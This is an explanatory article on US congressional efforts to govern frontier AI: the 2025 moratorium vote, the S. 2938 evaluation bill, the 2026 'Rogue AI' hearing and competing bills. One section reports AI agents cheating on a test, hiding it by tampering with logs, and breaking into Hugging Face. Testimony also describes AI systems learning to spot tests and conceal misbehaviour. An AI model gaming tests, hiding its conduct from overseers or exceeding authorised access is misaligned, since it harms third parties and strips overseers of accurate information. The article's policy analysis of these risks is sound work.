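# Congress and the governance of frontier AI and superintelligence

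## What Congress can do about AI, and the 99–1 vote of July 2025

The US Congress has a House of Representatives with 435 members and a Senate with 100. Since 2023 its members have argued about what federal law should require of frontier AI, the most capable general-purpose models at a given time. Some also want rules for superintelligence, AI that exceeds the best humans at virtually all cognitive tasks. They have held hearings and introduced many bills, but as of early December 2026 they have not enacted a general statute on either. A few companies and the President, who acts under older laws, make most decisions about how to build and release these systems. Members of both parties disagree about whether Congress could or should take over some of those decisions.

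In its best-known vote on AI, on July 1, 2025, the Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove a moratorium on state AI laws from a budget bill. The moratorium would have barred states from enforcing those laws for a fixed number of years. Advocates and analysts soon cited the margin as evidence of what Congress wants. How strong that evidence is depends on what Congress can do about AI and on the unusual procedure that brought the moratorium to the floor.

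### Powers and obstacles

Congress's most direct power is to pass statutes that bind companies. It could require developers to submit a frontier model for testing, or forbid its release until a government body approves. Because legislators cannot foresee every technical detail, a statute often sets the aim and leaves an agency to write and enforce the detailed rules. Congress can also override state law, which is called preemption. Under the Constitution's Supremacy Clause, federal law prevails over conflicting state law, and Congress may go further and bar states from regulating a whole field. It can also influence states by attaching conditions to federal grants. Congressional committees can question executives and officials under oath, and subpoena those who refuse to appear. This requires no new law, so a committee can do it even when every AI bill is stalled.

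A bill can stall at several stages. Each chamber refers a new bill to the committee that covers its subject, and the chair can leave it there without a vote. A bill that reaches the Senate floor usually needs 60 votes for cloture, the motion that ends debate, so 41 senators can stop it. Republicans held 53 seats in 2025, so they needed seven Democrats to pass an ordinary bill. Both chambers must then pass the same text, and the President can veto it. Overriding a veto takes a two-thirds vote in each chamber.

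Reconciliation is a special procedure that lets the Senate pass budget bills by a simple majority. The law caps Senate debate on these bills at 20 hours, so supporters don't need a cloture vote, which takes 60 votes, according to the Congressional Research Service (2026), Congress's own research staff. The Senate's Byrd rule bars provisions that are extraneous to the budget. If a senator objects to a provision and the chair agrees, the provision is removed and the rest of the bill stands. Waiving the rule takes 60 votes, according to Congressional Research Service guidance. The Senate parliamentarian, who advises on the rules, reviews the text in advance. The president can still veto a reconciliation bill. Presidents vetoed four of the first 25 that Congress sent them, and Congress overrode none of those vetoes, by the Congressional Research Service's count. The veto power hardly mattered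 in 2025 because President Trump wanted the bill.

Before 2025 Congress had used these powers on AI sparingly. The National Artificial Intelligence Initiative Act of 2020, which the European Parliamentary Research Service (2024) highlights among the early federal laws, dealt mainly with research, development and evaluation at federal agencies. In 2023 Chuck Schumer, then the Senate's Democratic majority leader, organized nine closed-door "AI Insight Forums" at which senators heard from technology executives and others. The resulting report emphasized new funding, and no frontier AI statute followed. In *The Next Senate Leader Must Avoid Closed-Door Hearings on AI*, Hickok and Rotenberg (2026) partly blame the secrecy, which they say left the press and public with little understanding of the proposals. Schumer blamed Republicans for walking away from negotiations. The effect of secrecy is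 hard to establish, since the bills would have needed 60 votes even if the forums had been public. In June 2025 the Congressional Research Service's *Regulating Artificial Intelligence* (2025) reported that there was still no federal law giving any agency broad authority over AI.

### A ban on state laws enters the budget bill

State legislatures had meanwhile passed dozens of AI laws, including laws on deepfakes, algorithmic discrimination and the imitation of artists' voices. Adam Thierer of the R Street Institute, a conservative-leaning think tank, proposed in 2024 that Congress temporarily stop them. In May 2025 Republicans on the House Energy and Commerce Committee added the idea to the One Big Beautiful Bill Act, the reconciliation bill that carried Trump's tax cuts. Tech Policy Press' *(AI Moratorium) Artificial Intelligence and Information Technology Modernization Initiative* (2025)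 reproduces the clause, which would have barred states and localities for ten years from enforcing any law regulating AI models, AI systems or "automated decision systems". States could still have passed such laws, as the Senate Commerce Committee's *Summary of AI Moratorium Provisions and Impacts on State Laws* points out, though few were likely to pass laws they could not enforce. Late changes confined the ban to systems in interstate commerce and exempted laws that carry criminal penalties. The House passed the bill, which contained no federal rules to replace the state ones, on May 22 by 215 votes to 214, according to IAPP.

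The Byrd rule was an obstacle to a plain ban in the Senate, because forbidding states to enforce their laws has no obvious effect on the federal budget. Ted Cruz of Texas, the Republican chair of the Senate Commerce Committee, therefore proposed a version on June 5 that required states to observe the moratorium if they wanted funds from the Broadband Equity, Access, and Deployment program (BEAD), which pays for internet connections in places that lack them. The parliamentarian accepted this on June 21. A June 25 revision let states keep "tech-neutral" laws that happen to affect AI and, according to Cruz, applied the condition only to a new $500 million fund for AI infrastructure.

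Maria Cantwell of Washington, the senior Democrat on the Senate Commerce Committee, argued in the committee's *Impacts of Section 0012 AI Moratorium Provisions on BEAD Funding* that the text applied to the whole $42.45 billion program. By her reading, it let the responsible agency take back money already committed and reissue it with the moratorium attached. It also stopped states from passing funds on to broadband builders until they certified compliance. Her example was Utah, which had $317 million in commitments, none of it yet passed on, and a law requiring businesses to disclose when customers are dealing with generative AI. Cruz rejected this reading. But he had tied the moratorium to broadband funding to satisfy a procedural rule, and this gave his opponents a new argument that worked especially well with senators from rural states.

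### The case for and against preemption

Big technology companies and venture capital firms strongly supported the moratorium. Meta, Microsoft and the investor Marc Andreessen backed it, as did Trump's technology advisers David Sacks and Michael Kratsios and his commerce secretary, Howard Lutnick, according to Bloomberg Government's *AI Titans Flex Clout to Leverage Tax Bill to Override State Laws* (2025). Their main argument was that fifty legislatures would produce a patchwork of conflicting rules. Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, told Cruz at a hearing in May that he could hardly imagine complying with fifty different sets of rules. Senator Bernie Moreno, an Ohio Republican whom Fortune (2025) quoted that month, argued that AI crosses state lines and that the Constitution gives Congress authority over interstate commerce. The Competitive Enterprise Institute's *The unfinished state AI regulation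 debate* adds that one state's standards can end up binding companies and customers in all the others. Supporters also pointed to China, whose developers face no such patchwork.

These arguments are strongest for frontier models. A company trains such a model once and offers it everywhere, so the strictest large state may in effect set the national rule, and voters elsewhere have no say in it. The arguments are weaker for state laws on how an insurer or a landlord uses software on local customers, which the moratorium also covered. The size of the patchwork of state laws is also open to question. The R Street Institute's *The Blackburn-Cruz AI Regulatory Pause Compromise Offers a Path Forward* refers to over 1,000 AI-related laws "popping up" across the country, whereas Bloomberg Government counted dozens that states had enacted. The larger figure is plausible only if it includes bills that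 legislators had only introduced.

Opponents of the moratorium ranged from the Heritage Foundation on the right to the Center for American Progress on the left. They included 40 state attorneys general and 17 Republican governors, led by Sarah Huckabee Sanders of Arkansas, who supported the rest of Trump's bill. Their common objection was that it would block state rules without federal ones to replace them. In his floor speech *AI Civil Rights Act*, the Oregon Democrat Merkley (2025) objected that the House had banned state rules without offering any plan of its own. Megan Garcia, a Florida mother who had sued the maker of a chatbot over her son's suicide, wrote to lawmakers that the moratorium would give companies "a license to develop and market dangerous products with impunity". Others objected to the moratorium's length. Representative Marjorie Taylor Greene, a Georgia Republican who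 had voted for the House bill, said that nobody knew what AI would be capable of in ten years.

Hung (2026), in *State Autonomy in AI Governance*, makes the fullest legal case against the ban. Hung argues that states serve as testing grounds, and that a ban covering every state ends the tests along with the mistakes. Hung also doubts that the House text was constitutional. Preemption ordinarily resolves a conflict between a federal rule and a state rule, but here there was no federal rule, and the Tenth Amendment reserves to the states the powers the Constitution does not give the federal government. The doubt has some basis in *Murphy v. NCAA* (2018), where the Supreme Court held that a valid preemption clause must regulate private parties and may not just give orders to state governments. Defenders could answer that the clause did regulate private parties, by granting AI companies a federal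 right to operate free of state rules. Cruz's version largely avoided the question, because a state could in principle refuse the money and keep its laws.

Hung leaves room for preemption. He would have Congress set federal baselines and share rulemaking with the states, with waivers for flexibility. Many senators who opposed the moratorium took a similar position, so voting against it did not mean they opposed all preemption.

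### The compromise and its collapse

Marsha Blackburn, a Tennessee Republican, was the moratorium's most persistent critic in her party. Her state had recently passed the ELVIS Act, which protects musicians from AI imitations of their voices. But in late June, Axios (2025) reported, she privately offered Cruz a shorter moratorium with exemptions. On June 29 the two announced a deal that cut the moratorium from ten years to five and exempted several kinds of state law, including laws on child online safety, child sexual abuse material and a person's name, voice and likeness.

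The exemptions protected a listed law only if it placed no "undue or disproportionate burden" on AI systems. Within hours, Arnold and Bullock (2025) argued in *The AI Moratorium*, a commentary from the Institute for Law & AI, that this condition probably undid the concession. The ELVIS Act applies almost entirely to AI, so nearly all of its burden falls on AI companies, which a court could well find disproportionate. Arnold and Bullock read the condition as applying to every item on the list, partly because a comma separates it from the last item. Companies could probably also sue a state themselves to stop it from enforcing a law. The R Street Institute replied that the new language only clarified an existing exemption for general laws, and predicted that states would stretch the exemption to regulate AI under other names. R Street may be right about how states behave, but its reply does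 not answer the textual argument about the ELVIS Act.

Blackburn abandoned the deal less than a day after announcing it. In a statement reprinted in *US Senate Drops Proposed Moratorium on State AI Laws in Budget Vote* (Hendrix, 2025), she said its language could let large technology companies keep exploiting "kids, creators, and conservatives". She joined Cantwell, Ed Markey of Massachusetts and Susan Collins, a Maine Republican, in an amendment to strike the whole provision. Cruz withdrew the compromise. He told the Senate that Trump had called it "a terrific agreement", and he blamed "outside interests" for its failure.

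Then, according to Axios (2025), Cruz suggested adopting Blackburn's amendment by voice vote, which leaves no record of how each senator voted. Blackburn asked for a recorded vote. After four in the morning, during a 27-hour series of amendment votes, 99 senators voted to strike the moratorium. Thom Tillis of North Carolina, a Republican who opposed the budget bill as a whole, cast the only vote against. The Senate passed the bill later that day, 51 to 50, with Vice President J.D. Vance breaking the tie.

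### What the 99 votes mean

Gross (2025) reports in *Senate votes 99-1 to remove AI moratorium from megabill* that Alexandra Reeve Givens of the Center for Democracy and Technology, a policy group, took the result as a sign of how unpopular unregulated AI is in both parties. Loesel (2025), on the other side of the argument, concluded in *The Senate Flashed a Yellow Light on AI* that a separate moratorium bill would have no chance of passing. Both rely on the margin, which is the least informative part of the story because there would have been no recorded count if Blackburn had accepted a voice vote.

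Cruz himself is among the 99. His view of state laws was the same, but he had lost, and voting no would have gained him nothing. Moreno, who had argued in May that only the federal government should set the rules, also voted to strike. For senators in their position, the easiest course was to drop the provision and avoid a recorded vote against their own governors and the parents' groups. Keeping it also put the budget bill at risk, because the bill had passed the House by one vote and Greene was threatening to oppose the final version if the AI language stayed in. A senator who cared mainly about the tax cuts could favor preemption and still want this provision removed.

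Blackburn voted yes for a different reason. She objected to preempting the states before federal protections existed. After the vote, she wrote in *On AI, Congress Just Provided a Huge Win for Children* (Blackburn, 2025) that states should act until Congress passes "federally preemptive legislation", such as her own Kids Online Safety Act. Cantwell wanted to save state consumer protection laws, but she too said that the vote made room for a national framework. Among the other Republicans, Rick Scott of Florida wanted states to keep innovating, while Ron Johnson of Wisconsin thought that a decade "might be a little long", so a shorter ban might have satisfied him. John Cornyn of Texas worried about his own state's new AI law but was also reluctant to see federal regulation. The Texas Tribune (2025) reported that he doubted Congress could write anything that would keep up with the technology.

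The count before the deal collapsed is a better measure of real opposition than the 99–1 vote. With all 47 Democrats in favor of striking the moratorium, four Republicans were enough, and Blackburn, Josh Hawley of Missouri, Rand Paul of Kentucky and Johnson had all come out against the ten-year version by late June. That made a narrow majority against one version of the text. Cruz maintained that the five-year version could have "passed easily", which is doubtful but not absurd. States Newsroom still listed Hawley, Johnson and Jerry Moran of Kansas as expected opponents on the last night, but Jim Steyer of the advocacy group Common Sense Media, who welcomed the provision's defeat, said that hours earlier it had looked as if it might survive. The Center for American Progress (2025), another opponent, attributes the defeat to poor drafting and to the contortions that reconciliation required.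 Loesel's forecast holds up even on these smaller numbers, because a moratorium would need 60 votes outside reconciliation and this one had trouble finding 50.

The vote was not a judgment on frontier AI either. The senators who led the fight against the moratorium talked mostly about children, musicians, robocalls and deepfakes. One advocacy group, the Alliance for Secure AI, planned advertisements reminding conservatives of past warnings, including Cruz's, about superhuman AI "going rogue". The moratorium would also have blocked state rules for frontier developers, but few senators seem to have based their votes on that.

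Striking the provision was also much easier than passing a federal law would be. It took a simple majority, and senators could support it for different reasons. A federal statute on frontier AI would need 60 senators to back a single text that settles what developers must do, which agency enforces it and how much state law survives. Cantwell, Blackburn, Cornyn and Cruz did not agree on those questions in July 2025. They could agree on narrow harms. In May, Trump had signed a bill of Cruz's that makes it a federal crime to share non-consensual nude images, real or AI-generated. But on Congress's wider record, Blackburn told the Senate on the morning of the vote, "This body has proven it cannot legislate on emerging technology" (quoted in Andrews, *US Senate abandons proposed state AI law moratorium as compromise falls through*).

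Supporters of preemption kept pursuing it. Brett Guthrie of Kentucky, who chairs the House committee that wrote the original text, told reporters that "we're still gonna work it", according to a July 2025 post on Inside Privacy, a blog of the law firm Covington & Burling. Trump signed an executive order against state AI laws in December 2025, and preemption returned to Congress in the 2026 bills.

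## The Hawley–Blumenthal evaluation bill and the superintelligence hearings

Josh Hawley and Richard Blumenthal, a Connecticut Democrat, were working on AI together long before the moratorium fight. In 2023 they led a Senate Judiciary subcommittee, and at its May hearing Sam Altman proposed that a federal agency license the most capable models. That September the two senators published a legislative framework that called for an independent oversight body to issue such licenses, but it never came to a vote.

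On September 29, 2025, three months after the moratorium vote, the two senators introduced a more cautious bill, S. 2938, the *Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act of 2025*. It leaves licensing for later and would first require developers to open their models to the Department of Energy, which would test them and then recommend permanent rules to Congress. In the press release *Hawley, Blumenthal Introduce Bipartisan AI Evaluation Legislation to Put Americans First* (2025), Senator Hawley's office argued that AI's risks were growing "unchecked and underreported".

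### What the bill requires

The bill covers any AI system whose training took more than 10²⁶ arithmetic operations. President Biden's 2023 executive order on AI, which Trump revoked in January 2025, used the same number to decide which developers had to report to the government. The Secretary of Energy could propose a new definition, but it would take effect only if Congress enacted a joint resolution approving it, which would be about as hard as passing the bill. Developers keep finding ways to get more capability out of the same amount of computation, so a fixed threshold will miss increasingly capable models.

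Anyone who designs, produces, owns or substantially modifies such a system for use in commerce is a covered developer. Covered developers would have to participate in the department's evaluation program and hand over, on request, whatever is needed for it. That can include source code, training data, details of how the model was trained, and its weights (the learned numbers that determine its behavior). No one could deploy a system without meeting these duties. Deploying a system means giving anyone outside the developer access to it, including by releasing it as open source. Violators would pay at least $1 million a day.

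The Secretary would have 90 days from enactment to set up the program. It would offer classified tests, some of them run by red teams, which attack a system as a skilled adversary would. The tests are meant to measure the likelihood of "adverse AI incidents", such as loss of control, deception of a system's operators, use as a weapon by an adversary, threats to critical infrastructure, and harm to civil liberties, competition or labor markets. Some of these definitions are very wide. Read literally, the definition of a "loss-of-control scenario" includes a chatbot ignoring a formatting instruction, because the chatbot has behaved contrary to its instructions.

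The bill also defines artificial superintelligence as AI that can work autonomously for long stretches toward broad objectives, can match or exceed human performance across most domains, and could modify itself in ways that "could plausibly circumvent human control or oversight". This is a lower bar than the usual definition, which requires AI to outperform the best humans. The label carries no penalty or ban. It matters only for the department's advice to Congress, which must cover whether AI is heading toward superintelligence and what the government could do about it, "including potential nationalization".

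Within 360 days of enactment, the Secretary would have to give Congress a detailed plan for permanent oversight, with recommendations on standards, licensing and monitoring computing hardware, and update it every year. The program would end after seven years unless Congress renewed it. The developers' duties have no expiry date, which looks like a drafting error, because companies would still have to participate after the program ended.

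### An invented model under the bill

Engineers estimate the computation used in training as 6 × parameters × training tokens. Parameters are roughly the model's weights, and tokens are the word fragments it learns from. The factor is 6 because each parameter takes part in about two operations per token when the model makes a prediction and about four more when the training process calculates the correction.

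Suppose a company trains a model with 1 trillion parameters on 20 trillion tokens. The estimated training compute is 6 × 10¹² × (2 × 10¹³) = 1.2 × 10²⁶ operations, which is 20% over the threshold. The department could ask for the weights and training data, test the model and send the company a report. If the company had cooperated, it could then release the model even if the report was alarming. If the company had stopped training at 15 trillion tokens, the total would have been 9 × 10²⁵ and the bill would not have applied, although the model might have been nearly as capable.

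If the company refused to cooperate and released the model anyway, a year of fines at the minimum rate would cost it $365 million. Fortune reported in October 2026 that Alphabet, Google's parent company, planned up to $205 billion of capital spending for the year, or about $560 million a day. A developer of that size could therefore pay a year of minimum fines with less than a day's capital spending. A court might impose more, since the bill sets no maximum, but the bill gives no guidance on how much. The fine would deter a smaller laboratory much more than it would deter Google.

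### Objections to the bill

S. 2938 contains no safety criteria and gives the Secretary no power to reject a model, but much of the press took it for a licensing law. Reason (2025), a libertarian magazine, wrote that developers would have to submit their models for "testing and approval", and Nextgov/FCW's *Senators propose federal approval framework for advanced AI systems going to market* (2025) described a ban on releasing any model that had not met the bill's "required safety criteria". Chemical Facility Security News' *Review* (2025), a commentary on a security-regulation blog, is more accurate. It concedes that the department could not regulate developers, but calls the duty to disclose, backed by a fine, a "de facto regulatory scheme" and says it would certainly grow into a real one.

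That prediction has some basis, because the plan for Congress must include recommendations on licensing, though Congress would still have to enact them. Delay is the more immediate risk, because the bill sets no deadline for the department to finish its tests or stop asking for material, and it leaves "participate" undefined. The bill requires no license, but a careful company would probably wait for some sign of approval before releasing a model, which would amount to licensing in practice. A hostile Secretary could keep the company waiting for months.

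Critics on the other side think the bill intervenes too late. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit that warns that superintelligence could kill everyone, published a mostly enthusiastic analysis, *The Hawley-Blumenthal AI Risk Evaluation Act* (2025). Its main domestic criticism is that developers need not disclose anything before they start training a model or use it inside the company. This is only partly right, because the bill covers developers that take steps to start a training run and fines them for any failure to participate, whether or not they ever release the model. But developers have to hand over materials only if the department asks, and they have no duty to announce a new model, so officials would have to know that it existed. A company could also argue that a model it keeps to itself is not "for use in interstate or foreign commerce".

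The department is a reasonable choice to do the testing because its national laboratories have supercomputers and staff cleared for classified work. But Chemical Facility Security News points out that the bill provides no new money, and 90 days is very little time to recruit experts in attacking frontier models, especially when the companies under test are trying to hire the same people. The Commerce Department's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) already tests advanced models, but the bill gives it no role. The sponsors answer that the plan for Congress must cover any new office or funding that permanent oversight would need, but that does not help the department in the first year, when it has to build the program.

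Axios' *Hawley and Blumenthal unveil AI evaluation bill* (2025) reports that the White House was warning at the time that regulation could hamper innovation and American competition with China. The threshold partly addresses this objection, since few companies can afford a training run of 10²⁶ operations. But a small firm that substantially modifies somebody else's large open model would also be a covered developer. The biggest companies would mainly face delay and the risk that their model weights, which are among their most valuable secrets, could be stolen. The bill has no rules on how the department should store the weights, though the department has long experience of guarding nuclear weapons designs.

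### The Hugging Face attack

In July 2026 OpenAI disclosed that its AI agents had broken into Hugging Face, a company that hosts models and code for developers. Chris Painter, president of METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, later described the attack to senators (Liu 2026, *Senate Hearing Weighs Threats From Unrestrained AI Agents After OpenAI Hack*). OpenAI had launched about 10,000 agents in a cybersecurity test. Roughly 1,200 of them joined a shared message board, where they exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files, and about 700 took part in the break-in. The agents had found ways to cheat on the test and spent days trying to hide this, partly by interfering with logs. Painter called the attack "just an offshoot" of that effort.

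The agents' behavior closely fits S. 2938's definitions of loss of control and scheming, but the bill probably would not have prevented the attack. OpenAI was running the agents in its own test, and the bill prohibits only the release of models. The department could have requested information about the model beforehand and might have learned something useful, but it could not have stopped the test. OpenAI would not have had to report the attack unless the department asked. MIRI's criticism about internal use looks stronger after July 2026 than when the bill was new.

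Hawley then opened an investigation as chair of a Homeland Security subcommittee on disaster management, in a letter to Altman dated September 9. He cited "new, disturbing evidence", according to Reuters' *OpenAI Faces US Senate Probe into Hugging Face Hack By Rogue AI Agents* (2026). Solender and Curi (2026), in *Scoop*, report that he called OpenAI "reckless" for not taking stronger action once its researchers knew that the agents had gone rogue. He also complained that the company had redacted important details from its published report, and he gave Altman until October 1 to answer 16 questions and supply documents.

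Two Democrats wrote to Altman separately. Blumenthal sent his letter the same day as Hawley and set a deadline of September 24, according to TechSpot's *OpenAI faces Senate probe over Hugging Face breach*. Chris Van Hollen of Maryland asked OpenAI to give federal cybersecurity agencies the information they need to assess its models. OpenAI replied that it had investigated extensively and published a detailed report, according to ABC News' *Senators from both parties question OpenAI on breach* (2026).

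Within a week Hawley and Blumenthal were also pressing congressional leaders for a vote on S. 2938. "Industry-led evaluations are not enough," they wrote in a letter described in *AI panic sparks rare bipartisan moment on Capitol Hill* (Solender, 2026). The timing was good in one respect, because current and former employees of Anthropic and OpenAI had just publicly warned of existential risk. But the bill needed 60 votes in the Senate, Trump and House Speaker Mike Johnson opposed new regulation, and the House was about to leave for a six-week recess until after the November election.

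### The hearing of September 30

Hawley's subcommittee heard five witnesses on September 30 at a hearing titled *Rogue AI* (2026). Altman did not testify. Hawley said Altman had declined an invitation. According to Roll Call's *Senators debate liability for ‘rogue’ AI agents* (2026), OpenAI said that the invitation had arrived only the Friday before and that the company had held dozens of meetings with members of both parties in recent weeks.

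Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher who leads a small forecasting nonprofit called the AI Futures Project, made the most far-reaching proposal. He wanted the government to reduce the share of computing power that Anthropic and OpenAI use for AI research and development, for example to 10%, which would leave more for customers and safety research. The share is around half, by the estimates he cited. In his opening statement, which he published as *Senate Testimony Sept 2026*, he argued that both companies plan to reach superintelligence by automating AI research itself, a form of recursive self-improvement. He said people would then depend on the AI systems' own explanations of what was happening, while those systems were getting better at recognizing tests and covering up misbehavior.

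A limit of this kind would address what companies do before release, which S. 2938 barely touches, but it would be hard to enforce. Someone would have to decide which computation counts as AI research, and companies would have a strong incentive to label their work as something else. Kokotajlo's test of success was whether progress toward automated research visibly slows, and regulators would need far better information than they have to judge that.

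LaCasse's *US Senate subcommittee tackles rogue AI risks, accountability* reports that Kokotajlo also called for transparency. He said developers should have to give third parties their incident logs, figures on how much computation they use for alignment and control research, and data that help predict how fast their systems will improve. The official account of the Hugging Face attack shows why he thought this was necessary. METR's investigators had six days at OpenAI's premises and were allowed to examine only one of several incidents. Kokotajlo compared this to investigating a death at Jurassic Park without being allowed to ask about the other dinosaurs that had escaped.

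Krishnan (2026) reports in *Senators Press for Liability and Transparency After ‘Rogue AI’ Incident* that Painter, whose organization had done that investigation, asked for more public disclosure of what frontier models can do and of incidents involving them. His written statement, *Chris Painter's testimony to the U.S. Senate on AI agent incidents* (2026), stresses that policymakers need reliable facts about how AI systems have behaved. S. 2938 would inform officials more than the public, because much of the testing would be classified and the department would send its reports to the developers and its recommendations to Congress.

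Marius Hobbhahn, who runs the evaluation group Apollo Research, came closest to addressing the bill's gap on internal use. He recommended "embedded evaluations", in which independent researchers get the same access as employees throughout a model's development. He also told the senators that companies could have fully automated AI researchers within two years. If Congress enacted S. 2938 in January 2027, the department's plan would be due around the end of that year, and Congress would then have to write and pass the permanent rules.

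Paul Ohm, a law professor at Georgetown, focused on what happens after an attack. He said that victims can already sue for negligence or under product liability law, and that the Federal Trade Commission can act against unfair and deceptive practices. Criminal hacking laws fit less well because prosecutors usually have to prove intent, which is difficult when an agent acts on its own. Ohm suggested amending the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act, the main federal hacking law, to let consumers sue developers and deployers over attacks by their agents. He proposed strict liability for deaths, serious injuries and damage to critical infrastructure, meaning a company would have to pay even if nobody could show that it was careless.

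Senators of both parties liked the idea of liability, as Law360's *Senate Panel Seeks To Hold AI Giants Liable For Rogue Hacks* reports, but they had not settled on a standard. *AI firms should be held liable for their models' actions, lawmakers say* (Graham, 2026) describes a bill that Hawley and Chris Murphy, a Connecticut Democrat, announced that week. According to Roll Call, the bill would apply to reckless design and reckless deployment, although Hawley's slogan, "if you break it, you pay for it", sounds like strict liability. Under the bill's standard, a victim of the next Hugging Face attack would have to prove recklessness, probably with documents that only the developer has. Liability also does little about a catastrophe too large for any company to pay for.

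The senators disagreed more sharply about speed, though not along party lines. Joni Ernst, an Iowa Republican, said that China would not pause if the United States did, and Gary Peters, a Michigan Democrat, also worried about slowing down alone. Ruben Gallego, an Arizona Democrat, asked why the Chinese government, which tightly restricts the internet and social media, would let rogue agents run loose in its economy. Those restrictions are a fair reason to expect China to control how people use agents, but a weaker reason to expect it to slow the development of more capable models.

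Hawley wanted more regulation than most Republicans on the panel, but he flatly rejected the antitrust exemption that AI companies were seeking. Kokotajlo had noted that the leaders of Anthropic, OpenAI and xAI agree on the need to "pace the frontier" but have not done it. Without an exemption, rivals that agreed to slow down together could face antitrust suits. A joint slowdown would therefore probably need a government order, which both Ernst and Peters were wary of.

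A day after AI executives signed voluntary commitments at the White House, Andy Kim of New Jersey, the subcommittee's senior Democrat, said such commitments were not enough. Ashley Moody, a Florida Republican, asked the witnesses about incident reporting. Blumenthal urged his colleagues to support S. 2938, but the subcommittee could not advance the bill because it is before Cruz's Commerce Committee. In October, Cantwell, the senior Democrat on that committee, released her own framework for catastrophic AI risks, according to Law360's *House, Senate Dems Pitch Plans To Clamp Down On AI Harms*.

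As of early December 2026, S. 2938 has not passed either chamber. The latest action listed on Legisletter's bill-tracking page, *S. 2938*, is the bill's referral to the Commerce Committee on the day the senators introduced it. The bill will expire when this Congress ends on January 3, 2027, and its sponsors would then have to reintroduce it.

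## The competing bills of 2026

The sponsors of S. 2938 wanted the government to study frontier models before Congress regulated them. In 2026 other members introduced bills that would impose duties on developers without waiting for a study. Most of these bills would also let the government stop a dangerous model. The sponsors of the 2026 bills disagree about how easily the government should be able to stop a model and how much state law should remain in force.

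### From the Great American AI Act to the FRONTIER Act

On June 4, Representatives Jay Obernolte, a California Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat, published a 269-page discussion draft of the Great American Artificial Intelligence Act, to gather comments before introducing a bill. Two more members of each party joined them. Obernolte had spent months looking for a Democrat who would accept preemption, according to a commentary from the Institute for Law & AI. Trahan wrote that the cyber capabilities of Anthropic's Mythos model had led her to support the bill.

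Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026) describes a draft bill that would require developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue to publish a framework explaining how they assess and limit catastrophic risks. The draft defines these as foreseeable risks of killing or injuring more than 50 people or doing more than $1 billion in property damage. Private auditors licensed by CAISI would check the companies, as the Washington Examiner's *The pitfalls facing the bipartisan AI regulation bill* explains. In return, the draft would for three years preempt state laws "specifically regulating the development" of AI models, but not state laws on how people use AI.

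Trahan's office said the draft would "federalize" the frontier safety laws of California, New York and Illinois, but Roll Call found no distinction in the text between federalizing a law and preempting it. OpenAI proposed much the same thing that week with its "reverse federalism", which the Institute for Security and Technology's *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026) describes as writing the three state laws into federal law and then preempting the states.

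Brad Carson, a former Democratic congressman who runs the advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation, said the draft would turn the current floor for state legislation into a federal ceiling. His group had already bought advertisements in Massachusetts urging Trahan to oppose any ban on state AI laws. On the right, Chip Roy of Texas called preemption a "non-starter". The opposition resembled the coalition against the 2025 moratorium, but its main complaint was weaker this time because the draft contained federal rules for frontier developers.

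Obernolte and Trahan introduced the frontier part of the draft on July 23 as the FRONTIER Act, H.R. 9925. *Congress moves at tech pace*, a post on the forum LessWrong, points out that this took seven weeks, which is fast for Congress on any subject.

The bill uses the same threshold as S. 2938, 10²⁶ operations, and places more duties on larger companies. Every frontier developer would have to publish a report on each new model it deploys and tell the government about critical safety incidents within 72 hours. Large developers would also have to publish a risk framework, hire an outside auditor every year and report regularly on the risks of models they use internally. Very large developers, with more than $5 billion in revenue and at least $10 billion in AI development spending over three years, would also have to retain an independent verification organization (IVO). An IVO is a private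 body, licensed by the government, with continuing access to the company's records, staff and systems.

Loss of control counts as a critical safety incident, so OpenAI would very probably have had to report the Hugging Face attack within three days, unlike under S. 2938. But the text of the *FRONTIER Act* (2026) has some odd gaps:

- A company enters the "large" tier only if it has more than $50 million in revenue as well as $1 billion in development spending. A laboratory that spent $20 billion on research and sold nothing would stay in the lowest tier, and a company heading straight for superintelligence might do just that.
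- Officials may raise the computing threshold but not lower it, although more efficient algorithms are a reason to lower it.
- IVOs would ask whether a model's expected benefits outweigh its catastrophic risk. A model with a real chance of killing thousands of people could pass if its expected benefits were large enough.

Verification would also start late. If the bill became law on January 1, 2027, the licensing rules would be due by June 30. Even if the government licensed the first IVO that day, companies would have another year to hire one, and the IVO could take six months to produce its first report. That report might not arrive until the end of 2028.

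The Secretary of Commerce could act sooner in an emergency. According to the *Section-by-Section Summary* (2026) from Trahan's office, the Secretary could suspend the development, release or internal use of a model that poses an imminent catastrophic risk. A provisional order would last 45 days and a final one 90, renewable only with a new finding. The company could demand a hearing, where the Secretary would bear the burden of proof, and then go to court. Defying an order could cost the company up to $10 million a day.

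The same section would make these orders the only way for any federal official to restrict a frontier model because of imminent catastrophic risk. A month earlier, the Commerce Department had used export controls to block two Anthropic models. The clause would discourage a repeat, though the department could cite other grounds.

The July bill also narrowed the preemption. It would stop states from adding their own duties on catastrophic-risk transparency, independent audits and incident reporting, but leave most other state AI laws alone. State attorneys general could enforce the federal rules. In *Obernolte, Trahan Introduce Bipartisan FRONTIER Act to Strengthen Oversight of Advanced AI* (2026), a release from Obernolte's office, Scott Peters, a California Democrat, praised uniform standards over a "fifty-state patchwork". Suhas Subramanyam, a Virginia Democrat, called the bill "not perfect"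 but wanted something this Congress could pass and the president would sign.

### The kill switch and the Senate draft

On the same day, Ted Lieu, a California Democrat, and Nathaniel Moran, a Texas Republican, introduced a narrower bill that would require developers of the most powerful models to be able to shut them down. The Department of Homeland Security could order a shutdown or other limits in certain emergencies, including a loss of control. Roll Call's *AI companies would need ‘kill switch’ under new bipartisan bill* (2026) puts the maximum fines at $2 million a day for having no kill switch and $20 million a day for disobeying an order.

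Moran argued that AI should keep advancing while people keep the ability to control it. A kill switch is hard to argue against and costs less than licensing. But the bill leaves the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency, part of Homeland Security, to decide which companies, models and incidents it covers. A switch also helps only if someone notices the problem in time, and the agents that attacked Hugging Face spent days hiding what they were doing.

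In September, Reuters reported on a Senate draft that went further. It would give developers a duty of care, requiring them to design their products with the aim of preventing catastrophic risks. The government could block the release of certain unsafe models, companies could challenge the decision in federal court, and the law would override state AI laws. Stan (2026) relays these terms in *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models* and names the three senators running the talks: John Thune, the Republican majority leader, Ted Cruz, and Amy Klobuchar, a Minnesota Democrat. The reported draft is therefore the same proposal as the "Thune–Klobuchar bill".

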